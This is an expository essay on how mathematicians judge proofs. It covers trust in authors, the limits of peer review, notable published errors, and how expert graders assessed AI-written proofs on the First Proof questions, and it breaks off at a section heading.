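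For primes of the form 4k+1, the same steps produce the flawed argument from Weber's study, but a different standard argument works. It uses the number (2P)² + 1, where P is the product of the primes on the list. Every prime factor of this number has the form 4k+1, though this takes a separate proof. If the list contains only 5, the number is 101, a prime of the right form. A number theorist might fill the gap with this argument without noticing that the author had the flawed one in mind.

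For 5k+2, a proof that relies on the phrase omits nearly all the work. The number 57 leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, but its prime factors, 3 and 19, leave remainders 3 and 4. The claim that there are infinitely many primes of the form 5k+2 follows from a theorem that Dirichlet proved in 1837 with much more advanced methods.

A reader who asks only whether a derivation exists will approve all three claims, because all three theorems have derivations. The standard view helps here only if the derivation has to come from the argument the author named. Even then, the reader will find the problem only by expanding the step, and the phrase "by a standard argument" invites them to skip that. The mathematicians who rejected the 4k+1 argument could see its false line, but a proof that says "by a standard argument" leaves the false line out.

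Familiarity with the field helps, because many number theorists know that Euclid's argument works for primes of the form 4k+3 but not 4k+1. But a referee with the habit that Andersen's referees described could still accept the phrase. The theorem is true and the famous method proves a nearly identical result, so a referee with less experience of such primes might see nothing surprising.

Andersen suggests that a new move becomes standard only after readers have checked it carefully in the proofs that use it. Those checks cover the move under the conditions of the earlier proofs, so someone who meets the phrase can ask what is different this time. If nothing relevant has changed, skipping the step adds little risk, and a reference to a full version would remove most of the remaining doubt. In the 4k+1 case, the remainder has changed from 3 to 1, and the step about prime factors no longer holds.

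## How the author's identity changes the verdict

Whether a reader works through the details behind a phrase such as "by a standard argument" depends partly on who wrote it. A reader will assume that a number theorist who wrote the three-line proof about the product of three consecutive whole numbers had the correct warrant for the last line in mind, but may suspect that a beginner who wrote it had the false one in mind. Because the text is the same in both cases, the author's identity is the reader's main clue to the missing warrant.

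Selden and Selden wrote in 2003 that mathematicians "seem to treat a proof as being independent from its author". Researchers have since asked mathematicians about this and shown them the same argument under different authors' names.

### Doubtful lines from students and from colleagues

Weber asked his eight mathematicians whether they would check a student's proof the same way as a mathematician's, and six said no. They generally expect more justification from a student. Mathematician G explained that a teacher strictly limits what a class may use to prove the next problem, whereas a mathematician can assume more. The readers of the five-line argument also disagreed about what an author may take for granted.

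Four of the eight also said they would be quicker to assume a dubious line is wrong if a student wrote it. Mathematician A said that if a mathematician friend gave him a proof, he would assume the steps were probably correct and work hard to justify each one. He is less inclined to work through odd-looking steps in a student's proof. Mathematician F usually assumes that something strange in a student's proof is nonsense, but looks deeper when the author is a mathematician. He wasn't sure whether this was fair, but said that if he gave every student the same benefit of the doubt, he "would never get done grading".

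A reader who trusts the author takes an odd line in a proof as a sign that they themselves have missed something, and looks for the justification. Without that trust, the reader takes the line as a sign of a mistake and stops looking, so they don't find out if it was right.

Trust can also lead a reader to stop checking. Mathematician A said that if he read a published proof in an unfamiliar field, he would probably believe it, and he would guess that any point he didn't understand was true. So the same person may check a trusted author's line harder or not check it at all, depending on whether he thinks he could find the warrant.

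Trust in the author mostly seems to have made readers in Weber's sessions more patient, including the four who got stuck on the perfect-number proof. It did not make them accept a false line, since all eight rejected the 4k+1 argument, which Weber also presented as a mathematician's work. But the student arguments and the mathematicians' arguments were different texts, so Weber's results can't show how much the author's identity affected the verdicts.

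### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reports interviews in which nine research-active mathematicians at one American university judged the same proofs, attributed first to a colleague and then to a student. The researchers had written a complete and an abbreviated version of three proofs, at the level of an introductory course on proof. The mathematicians first read the abbreviated versions, believing that a colleague had presented them in a lecture, and said whether they were correct and suitable for teaching. The interviewers then showed them the abbreviated proofs again, said that a student had written them, and asked for a verdict and a mark out of ten. They also asked for marks for the complete versions.

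One proof showed that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. Another showed that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. The third was about a relation between angles, where x ~ y means that sin²x + cos²y = 1. The task was to show that ~ is an equivalence relation, meaning that it has the three properties below. The abbreviated version didn't state the scope of the variables, shown here in italics.

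1. Every x is related to itself. *Let x be a real number.* Since sin²x + cos²x = 1, x ~ x.
2. If x ~ y, then y ~ x. *Let x and y be real numbers.* Suppose sin²x + cos²y = 1. Replacing sin²x with 1 − cos²x, and cos²y with 1 − sin²y, gives sin²y + cos²x = 1.
3. If x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. *Let x, y and z be real numbers.* Suppose sin²x + cos²y = 1 and sin²y + cos²z = 1. Adding the two equations and removing cos²y + sin²y, which is 1, leaves sin²x + cos²z = 1.

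The italicized phrases only state what kind of object each letter stands for, and the problem already specifies that the letters are angles. A mathematician can follow the algebra without them. But when one of the nine graded this proof as a student's work, she said that leaving out the phrases would matter if she had focused on such statements in class.

The mathematicians generally thought the abbreviated proofs were good when they believed a colleague had written them, and some did not read them very critically. One said she had assumed from the start that the proof would be correct. A mistake would have surprised her so much that she would have wondered whether a student had copied the notes incorrectly. Five said the gaps were not much of a problem in this setting, and one of them approved of a gap because it would make students ask themselves why the step works.

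Most of the mathematicians interviewed were more critical of the same text when they believed a student had written it. Davies and colleagues report that the scores from these interviews show the same pattern. Miller, Infante and Weber (2018) found in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* that mathematicians often gave a proof full marks when they attributed it to an instructor but different marks when they attributed it to a student.

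Much of this difference comes from the purpose of the proof and has little to do with trust. A colleague's lecture is supposed to explain a theorem, while a student's proof is supposed to show what the student understands, so a teacher can reasonably want to see steps she would skip herself. One of the nine tells her classes, "I can do that, but you can't." Three said they would be more lenient with an exam than with homework, because students have little time in an exam. One of these three would also accept one of the abbreviated proofs from a real analysis student, but would find it less convincing in an introductory course.

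One mathematician did infer what the author must have known. In the proof about n² + 1, she didn't mind the jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", the same step as line 4 of the five-line argument, with 2 in place of 3. She said nobody would write the rest of that page without understanding the step. Her evidence about the author came from the proof itself, and it counted in a student's favor.

The study can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the task. Everyone first judged the colleague's version as a piece of teaching and then marked the student's version, and marking invites more criticism whoever wrote the proof. The proofs were also all correct, so the results show that readers expect different amounts of detail from different authors, but not that trust makes them miss errors. Higher status doesn't always bring more leeway. Davies and colleagues cite interviews by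 Lew and Mejía-Ramos in which mathematicians held textbook proofs to higher standards of rigour than proofs on a blackboard or by students.

### Adding a famous name

A stricter test is to assign readers at random to see or not see the author's name. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe three online experiments of this kind in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*. The first had 190 research-active mathematicians in Australia and Britain and 194 British undergraduates. Each person read three arguments and used a slider to rate how persuaded they were by each, from 0 to 100 per cent. For each argument, the website randomly showed or hid the source.

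One argument, by the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, supports the unproved conjecture that the decimal digits of π contain a million sevens in a row. He reasons that the digits seem to behave like random ones, and a long enough random sequence should contain any given string. Another, by J. E. Littlewood, consisted of a picture. His theorem says that if a continuous, increasing function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself is applied repeatedly to any point, the point either stays where it is or gets closer and closer to a point that the function doesn't move. The third was an ordinary textbook proof by induction that the nth prime is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹.

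In the second experiment, with 71 American mathematicians, the researchers replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya about the area under a polynomial's graph. In the third, with 214 mathematicians, they used the original arguments but told participants to rely only on the information in the argument. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings without and with the author's name.

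| Argument | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Induction (textbook) | 82 → 80 | not used | 90 → 84 |
| Area (Pólya) | not used | 79 → 79 | not used |

Naming Gowers or Littlewood as the source raised the ratings every time, by 10 to 24 points, but naming the source of the two formal proofs did not significantly change their ratings. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's authority only matters when the reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. Readers had little doubt about the formal proofs but a lot about the other two arguments.

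Littlewood's name did not raise the undergraduates' ratings of the picture, which fits this explanation. Their average rating fell from 41 to 34, a difference that was not significant. Thirteen of the 36 students who commented on the picture objected that a picture is not a proof, compared with two of the 35 mathematicians. One student called proving with a graph "a cardinal sin". Students who were sure that the argument didn't count had no doubts that Littlewood's reputation could resolve.

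One mathematician assumed that Gowers, as a reputable author, would have told readers about any evidence against the claim, so his name might itself support the claim. This assumption relies on Gowers being honest and knowing the subject well enough to have heard of any evidence against the claim. A reader could reason similarly about a gap, and assume that a competent author would have noticed if the omitted step failed.

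The evidence that an author's name doesn't affect how people rate formal proofs is weaker than the evidence that it affects how they rate informal arguments. Only 60 people rated Pólya's proof, and the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so his name could have had as large an effect as Gowers's did in the same experiment. The induction proof is better evidence, because in both experiments that used it, its average rating was lower when the textbook was named. But neither proof contained an error or a gap that was hard to fill. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos expect names to matter more when a formal proof is very difficult or the reader has little time, but they didn't test this.

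If they are right, the author's name should matter most at the lines where readers hesitate. It should matter little for the 4k+1 argument once a reader has thought of the number 9.

### What mathematicians say makes them accept a theorem

Surveys cover more mathematicians than these studies, but they mostly ask about accepting theorems rather than checking proofs line by line. In *Mathematicians’ criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a leading research institute in Germany. At least 114 were full professors. The respondents used a six-point scale to rate their agreement with statements of the form "In my mathematical work I assume that a mathematical theorem is valid, if..."

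The mathematicians agreed most with accepting a theorem after checking its proof step by step. This is as expected, since anyone who accepts theorems on weaker grounds would accept them on this one too. They agreed moderately with three other grounds: partly checking the proof, knowing that many mathematicians had checked it, and seeing it in a refereed journal. A minority accepted only step-by-step checking. The rest split almost equally between those who relied more on their own partial checks and those who relied more on journals.

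Full professors relied less on journals and on other mathematicians' checks than postdoctoral researchers did. Dreher and Heinze suggest that this could come from experience, including refereeing. Professors may also know more mathematics and so need other people's judgment less, which would fit the idea that authority matters only when a reader is uncertain.

An earlier survey by Heinze (2010), *Mathematicians' individual criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, asked more directly about trust in authors. It tentatively concluded that mathematicians "only trust their colleagues in exceptional cases". But Sommerhoff and Ufer (2019) report in *Acceptance criteria for validating mathematical proofs* that the three most common reasons Heinze's 40 participants gave for accepting a proof included that colleagues with high standards had produced it. Both results can be right if each mathematician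 trusts only a few colleagues in this way.

Sommerhoff and Ufer studied how school students, university students and mathematicians judge proofs in teaching. All three groups mostly referred to the proof's logical structure or to individual steps, and nobody mentioned social reasons such as the author's reputation. This needn't conflict with the interviews about colleagues' and students' proofs, because readers have no reason to mention the author when every proof comes from a classroom, even if they expect more detail from a student.

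People may also be unaware that the author's name influences them. Many of the mathematicians who later asked Inglis and Mejia-Ramos about the purpose of the experiments were surprised by the results. The randomized experiments are therefore better evidence of a name's effect than mathematicians' own accounts.

### Whether an author's record is good evidence

A reader might consider the author because a good record makes an unexplained line more likely to be correct. Suppose that one line in 100 is false in a colleague's proofs and one in five in a student's, and that every false line looks odd to the reader, as does one true line in ten. Out of 1,000 lines by the colleague, 10 are false and 99 are true but odd, so about 9 per cent of the odd lines are false. Out of 1,000 lines by the student, 200 are false and 80 are true but odd, so the proportion is about 71 per cent. These error rates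 are invented, but they show how Mathematicians A and F could reasonably react differently to the same line.

The objection is that trusting the author lets errors through. In this example, a reader who accepts all the colleague's odd lines is right 91 per cent of the time but misses every error. The colleague's record justifies looking for a warrant for an odd line, as Mathematician A said he would, but not accepting the line without looking.

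A colleague's record also counts for less once the reader has looked hard for the reason behind a line and can't find one. If the reader finds the reason for nine out of ten of the true lines that looked odd, about 10 true lines remain unexplained, along with the 10 false ones. An unexplained line is then as likely to be false as true, so the colleague's record is a poor reason to accept it. The four readers who withheld a firm verdict on the perfect-number proof responded sensibly, even though the proof was correct.

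This calculation assumes that the reader never finds a convincing but wrong reason for a false line. A reader who is sure that a reason exists may too easily accept a bad one, or settle for a few examples like those that fit the false line in the 4k+1 argument. The 20 mathematicians in the two studies didn't make this mistake, but they read that argument under favourable conditions.

Distrust can also lead to wrong verdicts. A reader who treats all the student's odd lines as errors rejects 80 correct lines along with the 200 false ones. A student can ask the teacher to reconsider a mark, but an unknown author may never get the chance to explain an unusual step that a reader has dismissed.

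An author's record may also make them look more reliable than they are, because readers who trust an author check less and so find fewer mistakes. The record is better evidence if sceptical readers have worked through the earlier proofs, or if other mathematicians have used the results in ways that would have exposed an error. Even then, it may be little help in judging a step that uses methods from a field new to the author.

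## What peer review checks and which errors get through

Referees for mathematics journals usually know who wrote a paper, but they may trust an author's record only in the field where the author earned it. If a specialist in one subject starts using the methods of another, referees pay more attention to those parts. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, reports this from interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for journal publishers. He asked the editors to describe how their journals handle manuscripts and collected documents they were willing to share, including 100 detailed referee reports and 120 short opinions on whether a result is important.

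The study is good evidence of how review works, but it can't show how often review fails, because the interviewees mostly spoke about highly ranked journals and chose which documents to hand over.

### How a journal decides that a proof is correct

Editors at the most prestigious journals usually begin by asking several mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters. They look for a referee to check the proofs only if the replies are favourable. Senior mathematicians tend to give the opinions, and younger ones tend to do the checking. One interviewee said that older mathematicians who can see how to prove a lemma (an intermediate result) tend not to read the author's proof of it. Such a referee supplies their own warrant, as some readers in Weber's study did, and wouldn't notice an error in the author's reasoning.

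Most papers get only one full report, because editors think it wasteful for two people to do so much work. Interviewees said refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average, compared with two to six in other disciplines. Some had spent 50 hours on a paper, and one had done nothing else for about six weeks. A referee who spends ten hours on a 34-page paper, a length one referee called very long, has less than 18 minutes for each page.

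Editors said that ideally a referee would check every line, but in practice they want the referee to become convinced that the results are most likely true. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines similarly say that referees should be "reasonably convinced" that a paper is accurate. In some of the reports Greiffenhagen collected, the referee certifies that everything is correct, while in others the referee admits to not having checked everything but is comfortable with the overall structure. An editor who receives a sketchy report sometimes asks for another, but may publish the paper anyway if it has already waited a long time.

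All the interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness. Granville, a number theorist who edits several journals, agrees, and says the referee must make a serious effort to verify the details. One editor in Greiffenhagen's study said the author is 100 per cent responsible and the referee 85 per cent. Some young mathematicians want a journal to accept a result before they build on it, so that they know it is right. Interviewees disapproved of this.

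Authors and referees risk relying on each other to catch errors. A referee may skip a lemma that looks routine because a careful author has vouched for it, and the author may then feel surer of the lemma because a referee has approved the paper.

Referees also rely on reputation because they have little time. One editor said the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's work gets. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society announced that two of its journals would hide authors' names from referees to reduce bias. Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought this impractical, since referees can find most papers online. Granville objects that referees who don't know the author write shorter and less helpful comments about mistakes.

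### What referees read closely

Smaller studies had already found that referees don't check everything. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed 13 editors in 2010, and only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof. Mejía-Ramos and Weber asked 54 mathematicians how they referee and found that they disagree about whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who read closely only where a proof surprises them and also take the author's reputation into account.

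Greiffenhagen's much larger group of interviewees gave a similar account. Many said reading line by line is the wrong way to find out whether a paper is fundamentally correct. They look first for the main structure, then for the few places where the argument needs something new. One opens a 70-page paper at page 37 if he knows from his own attempts at the problem that the difficulty must be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and believed the second part because it was plausible.

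Referees become suspicious when a result seems too strong or the methods seem too weak to prove it. A sudden drop in detail can also make them suspicious. But a false lemma that resembles a true one may show none of these signs.

According to the interviewees, referees rarely find mistakes that invalidate a result, and usually find typos, other trivial slips, and places they can't follow. A referee who is stuck may not know whether the author has made an error or the referee has missed something. One referee objected to a proof in his first report, then wrote in his second that he was no longer sure why. An interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper they believed to be wrong without finding a mistake.

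Publication doesn't always settle a dispute over a proof. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory, appeared in 2021 in a journal where he is chief editor. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already identified one corollary whose proof they could not follow and concluded that small changes would not fix the proof strategy. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory. Many mathematicians still withhold judgment on the proof.

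Review can catch a serious error when a referee insists on understanding each step. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and one of the referees, Nick Katz, sent him frequent questions by email. Wiles answered them easily until Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. Katz had missed the same problem when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor eventually repaired the argument. Few papers are checked this closely, because few results are so important.

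Granville describes a common error that an ordinary referee can easily miss, in which an author quotes a result from the middle of an article without an assumption stated at the start. Suppose an author assumes at the start of an article that n is never a perfect square, and 20 pages later states that the divisors of n come in pairs of different numbers. Someone who quotes only the later statement could apply it to 9, where 3 pairs with itself. A referee who looks up the quoted statement will find it word for word, and will notice the missing assumption only by reading the earlier pages or knowing the subject well.

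### Finding errors by using a theorem

One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Much of the remaining certainty comes later, as other mathematicians use the result. Someone who applies a theorem may reach a conclusion that conflicts with what they know, and go back to look for the mistake. Authors also return to their own results, and one interviewee thought they find more errors in their papers than anyone else does. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers million-dollar prizes for solving seven famous problems, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

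Granville took part in one example. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a theorem about primes that lie unusually close together. The average gap between primes near a number N is about ln N, or about 14 near a million. Goldston and Yildirim claimed to prove that infinitely many gaps are smaller than any given fraction of the average, however small. Nobody had previously proved this even for a tenth of the average. The preprint detailed the new part of the argument but only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas. Experts believed the lemmas because similar ones were already in the literature.

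Granville and Kannan Soundararajan then developed the method further and deduced that infinitely many gaps between primes are at most 16. Number theorists believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, which would make this true. But the result seemed to follow too easily, so Granville and Soundararajan retraced their steps and found a counterexample to one of the sketched lemmas. The lemma, about integrals in many dimensions, holds in low dimensions but fails in high ones, so their deduction failed too. Goldston and Yildirim, working with János Pintz, later found a correct version of their own argument. The best bound that Granville reports for gaps that occur infinitely often is 246.

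In this case, mathematicians found the error by using the proof before a journal had published it. Granville and Soundararajan knew where to look, though, because they had already asked for more details of this lemma, and the authors had told them it was hard to work out.

Use by other mathematicians did much less to expose an error by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In *Univalent Foundations*, a set of lecture slides, Voevodsky (2014) describes a paper he wrote in 1992–93 that supported a new theory in algebraic geometry. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and relied on it in their own work, but nobody noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999 or 2000, while he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step.

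Voevodsky could not save the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, so the main results survived. The corrected argument appeared in 2006. The mistake had stood for about seven years while other mathematicians were using the paper. Voevodsky thought this happened because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author, the argument is hard to check, and it looks like others they know to be correct.

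People who use a theorem test the theorem but may never test its proof. The 4k+1 primes argument, for instance, uses a false line to reach a true conclusion. People could rely for centuries on there being infinitely many primes of this form without meeting a contradiction, unless they used the false line itself, by assuming, say, that 21 has a prime factor of the form 4k+1. Use without contradiction is therefore good evidence that a theorem is true, but weaker evidence that its published proof is sound, and it can't reveal errors in papers that nobody uses.

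### A false theorem that stood for 22 years

Voevodsky's other known error was worse. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem connecting homotopy types with ∞-groupoids. Homotopy types are shapes that count as the same if they have the same structure under continuous deformation. ∞-groupoids are algebraic structures that record paths in a shape, deformations of those paths, deformations of the deformations, and so on. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

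He gave two explanations. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the proof was wrong, so it wasn't clear whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample. Second, both authors had strong reputations by then, and nobody came forward to challenge them. Other researchers stopped using the result, so there was no chance that further use would settle the matter.

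A valid counterexample refutes a theorem even if nobody can find the bad step in the proof. But readers have to check the counterexample too. They can easily verify that 9 has no prime factor of the form 4k+1, while Simpson's counterexample took a research paper to explain. That long argument contradicted Voevodsky's own long proof, and Voevodsky trusted his proof.

In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* (2015), Voevodsky explained that the authors had proved a claim in all the difficult cases, but that it was false in the simple one, which "we never bothered to check." Authors and referees are both likely to skip such a check because the simple case looks the least likely to fail. After accepting the counterexample, Voevodsky added a warning to *Publications*, a list of his papers, that the main theorem is false and that the error is "probably" in the proof of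 Lemma 3.4.

News of an error can spread slowly, as it did in the case of Daniel Biss, which Granville describes. In the early 2000s Biss published papers in homotopy theory in several leading journals, including the *Annals of Mathematics*. Nikolai Mnev found that a mistake in Proposition 4.5 of the *Annals* paper invalidated its main result. He quietly told Biss and other experts, and waited for a correction. Biss and his colleagues tried to fix the mistake but failed. After four years Mnev published his observations because he worried that others would build on the work. Another journal retracted a different paper by Biss in 2017, 15 years after publishing it, on the grounds that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results were false.

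### Why a repairable proof matters less

Voevodsky stressed to the magazine that the problem with the 1991 paper was the theorem itself, not "some gap in the proof." Mathematicians make this distinction because other papers usually depend on what a theorem states. Results that follow from a true theorem remain true while somebody repairs its proof. If the theorem is false, those results lose their support, and someone has to work out which of them hold for other reasons.

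A faulty proof may also contain most of a correct one. Granville calls a plan "robust" if it can survive the failure of some of its details, and thinks mathematicians often value the plan more than the details. Goldston and Yildirim kept enough of their plan to reach their goal. When Wiles's proof failed, most of the leading researchers Granville describes praised what he had achieved and hoped he would finish.

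Nobody can be sure whether an error in a proof can be repaired until someone repairs it or refutes the theorem. Voevodsky describes a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1. The mistake left almost all the paper's claims unsupported. A new proof became public only in 1993, and it replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex arguments. Mathematicians took many more years to accept it. The error turned out to be repairable, but it would have been reckless to assume so until at least 1993.

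Repairing a proof also affects people who used the faulty step directly. Anyone who had applied Voevodsky's original lemma, and not just the theorems he derived from it, had to check that the weaker version was enough. He reported that it was, but a weaker lemma won't always be enough.

### How many published proofs are wrong

There is no good estimate of how many published mathematics papers contain errors. The figure people quote most often comes from Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Maurice Lecat's 1935 catalogue listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but it doesn't give the number of papers examined, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Neither source separates errors that invalidate a theorem from those that a reader can fix.

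Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought serious mistakes were rare. He suggests one sign of this is that mathematicians tell each other stories about such mistakes, especially those in famous journals. But they can only tell stories about errors that somebody has found, and people look hardest at important papers, so a false theorem in an obscure paper may never become a story.

Voevodsky has two known errors in about 60 papers, or roughly 3 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since it took a listener who checked every step to find one error, and Voevodsky took 22 years to accept the other. His record also isn't representative of mathematicians in general, because few attract so much attention or write such difficult papers. A useful estimate would need experts with enough time to recheck a random sample of published papers.

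### Searching for errors with language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it practical to look for errors in thousands of papers. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. The reported error rates were 11.4 per cent in dynamical systems, 9.6 per cent in numerical analysis and 13.6 per cent in a partial sample of papers on history and general topics.

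These are the rates at which software flagged papers, and Rivin does not report how many errors people confirmed. The share of papers with real errors could be much lower. For example, if only 2 per cent of papers contain a real error, and a checker catches all of these but wrongly flags 8 per cent of the sound papers, it will flag about 10 per cent of all papers, and about four out of five of its reports will be wrong.

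The published figures don't agree either. The paper gives both 37,000 and 65,000 as the number of papers analysed, while the counts by field in its main table add up to 48,996. It gives the error rate in category theory as both 0 and 6.1 per cent. In geometric topology, the rate is 3.6 per cent of 446 papers in the text, but 6.5 per cent of 13,209 papers in the abstract that Rivin posted online.

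Rivin's examples include seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. The system labelled four of them "both wrong", meaning that its own attempt at the mathematics had failed too. It labelled two others wrong and one incomplete. In one of the "both wrong" cases, the system's explanation of Euler's error uses a series with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The system correctly gives the sum as (1 + x)/(1 − x³), but wrongly describes the gaps between the exponents as unbounded, when they are always 1 or 2. A reader therefore can't accept the explanation without redoing the work.

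The study can't measure what gets past referees, because authors can post papers on arXiv without peer review. Its verdicts also mix mistakes with omissions. In category theory the system labelled 29 per cent of results "paper-incomplete", a label that would fit much writing that mathematicians consider normal.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. Experts examined 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83 per cent), though most were minor. About half of the mistakes reported across the whole collection involved mathematics or formulae. But these are papers about AI, in which a wrong symbol in a formula may not affect the conclusion. A model that is right about such slips may be much worse at judging a missing step in a long proof.

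Later work has mostly tested models on errors that people have already found. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. In its method, a model rewrites each proof as small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and proof. The model then checks the modules one at a time, including whether the assumptions of a lemma hold where the proof uses it. This could catch the misquoted results that Granville describes, if the rewritten version includes the missing assumption.

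The method found more of the known errors than asking a model to judge the whole proof at once, and it made fewer reports that matched no known error. Some of those unmatched reports may be correct, because Barkallah and colleagues knew only about errors that the authors had disclosed. A model could therefore be penalized for reporting a real error that nobody had noticed.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a set of open-source language models, also describes a test built from authors' corrections to their preprints. It warns that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both can involve only a couple of symbols. Referees can also have trouble telling whether a gap is serious, but they can ask the author.

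Neither set of author-corrected papers gives an error rate, because the researchers chose papers they knew were faulty. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that OSVerify, an automated checker from his own research, found mistakes in each of 11 preprints, but these were AI-written manuscripts from OpenAI. When a search reports new errors in a paper by human mathematicians, experts still have to confirm them, which can take as long as refereeing the paper again.

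## How expert graders have judged AI-written proofs

Many tests of AI systems in mathematics ask for a final answer that software can mark. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) cites FrontierMath as an example, a set of several hundred hard problems whose answers are all whole numbers or formulas. A correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since even the flawed 4k+1 argument reaches a true conclusion. When the answer is a proof in ordinary prose, somebody has to read it. Here, "graders" means people with mathematical training who judge AI-written proofs.

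Expert graders first judged AI-written proofs in competitions. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, write proofs for six problems worth seven marks each. *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level in 2025. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the company's own score in July 2025 as 35 out of 42. Olympiad problems are unlike research questions, and the organisers know a solution to each one in advance. Daniel Spielman, a mathematician at Yale, complained to Howlett that nearly all papers about using language models for mathematics came from the companies that make the models.

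### Ten questions with hidden answers

Spielman and ten other mathematicians responded by launching First Proof on 5 February 2026. They published ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger projects. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The mathematicians posted encrypted copies of these proofs and released the key on 13 February, which gave others about a week to try the questions.

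The setters ran Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on the questions, without follow-up prompts, and each setter commented on the best answers to their own question. They did not organise any formal grading.

| Question | What the setter found in the best answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Stochastic analysis | Cited a rough sketch on the setter's website as a detailed proof |
| 2. Representation theory | Relied on a false claim about which functions exist |
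| 3. Algebraic combinatorics | Used a trivial construction that the question had ruled out |
| 4. Inequality for polynomials | Made a false claim, then left the ending without details |
| 5. Algebraic topology | Stated essentially the right result, but sketched or garbled parts of the proof |
| 6. Spectral graph theory | Gemini's proof had a vague ending; ChatGPT's answer admitted failure |
| 7. Lattices in Lie groups | Relied on a false lemma |
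| 8. Symplectic geometry | Joined local pieces together incorrectly, though with much work the proof could be repaired |
| 9. Tensor analysis | Essentially correct |
| 10. Numerical linear algebra | Correct, and faster than the setter's own method |

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that, by this count, the public models solved two of the ten questions. The person who set question 10 hadn't thought of the main idea in the AI answer, but found it in an older paper that the answer didn't cite.

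Some setters rejected proofs because the overall plan could not work. Question 4 is about an inequality that holds for polynomials whose roots are all real numbers and fails for some others. The AI proof never used the condition on the roots, so if it worked, it would also prove the inequality for polynomials where it fails. The five-line argument has a similar warning sign, since it never uses the fact that 3 is prime. For question 7, Shmuel Weinberger pointed to known examples that satisfy everything the AI proofs assumed but not their conclusion. The plan for question 8 was repairable, but Mohammed Abouzaid could tell there must be a gap before he found an error, because the proof put the surface into a standard position near each corner and each edge without discussing whether these choices fit together. He had to read one version carefully to find its false line, that the edges and the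 corners have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. They must overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

The setters had already solved the problem when they made these judgments, so they were better informed than most referees and may have seen more easily than other readers would that a plan could not work.

### A verdict that OpenAI reversed

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February OpenAI had reduced the number to five, on questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had thought its proof for question 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the setter's commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

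OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and passed drafts between it and ChatGPT for checking. For some questions they chose the best of several attempts. At least one wrong proof still got through, though OpenAI didn't say how much of this help went into question 2.

Other participants had similar trouble. Howlett reported that experts began questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the setters released their own. Lauren Williams, one of the setters, told Johnson in June that AI had solved around six to eight of the ten problems, though nobody had formally graded the answers (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Her estimate covers more systems than the setters tested themselves, and some of those systems had human help.

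### The false step in a proof for question 2

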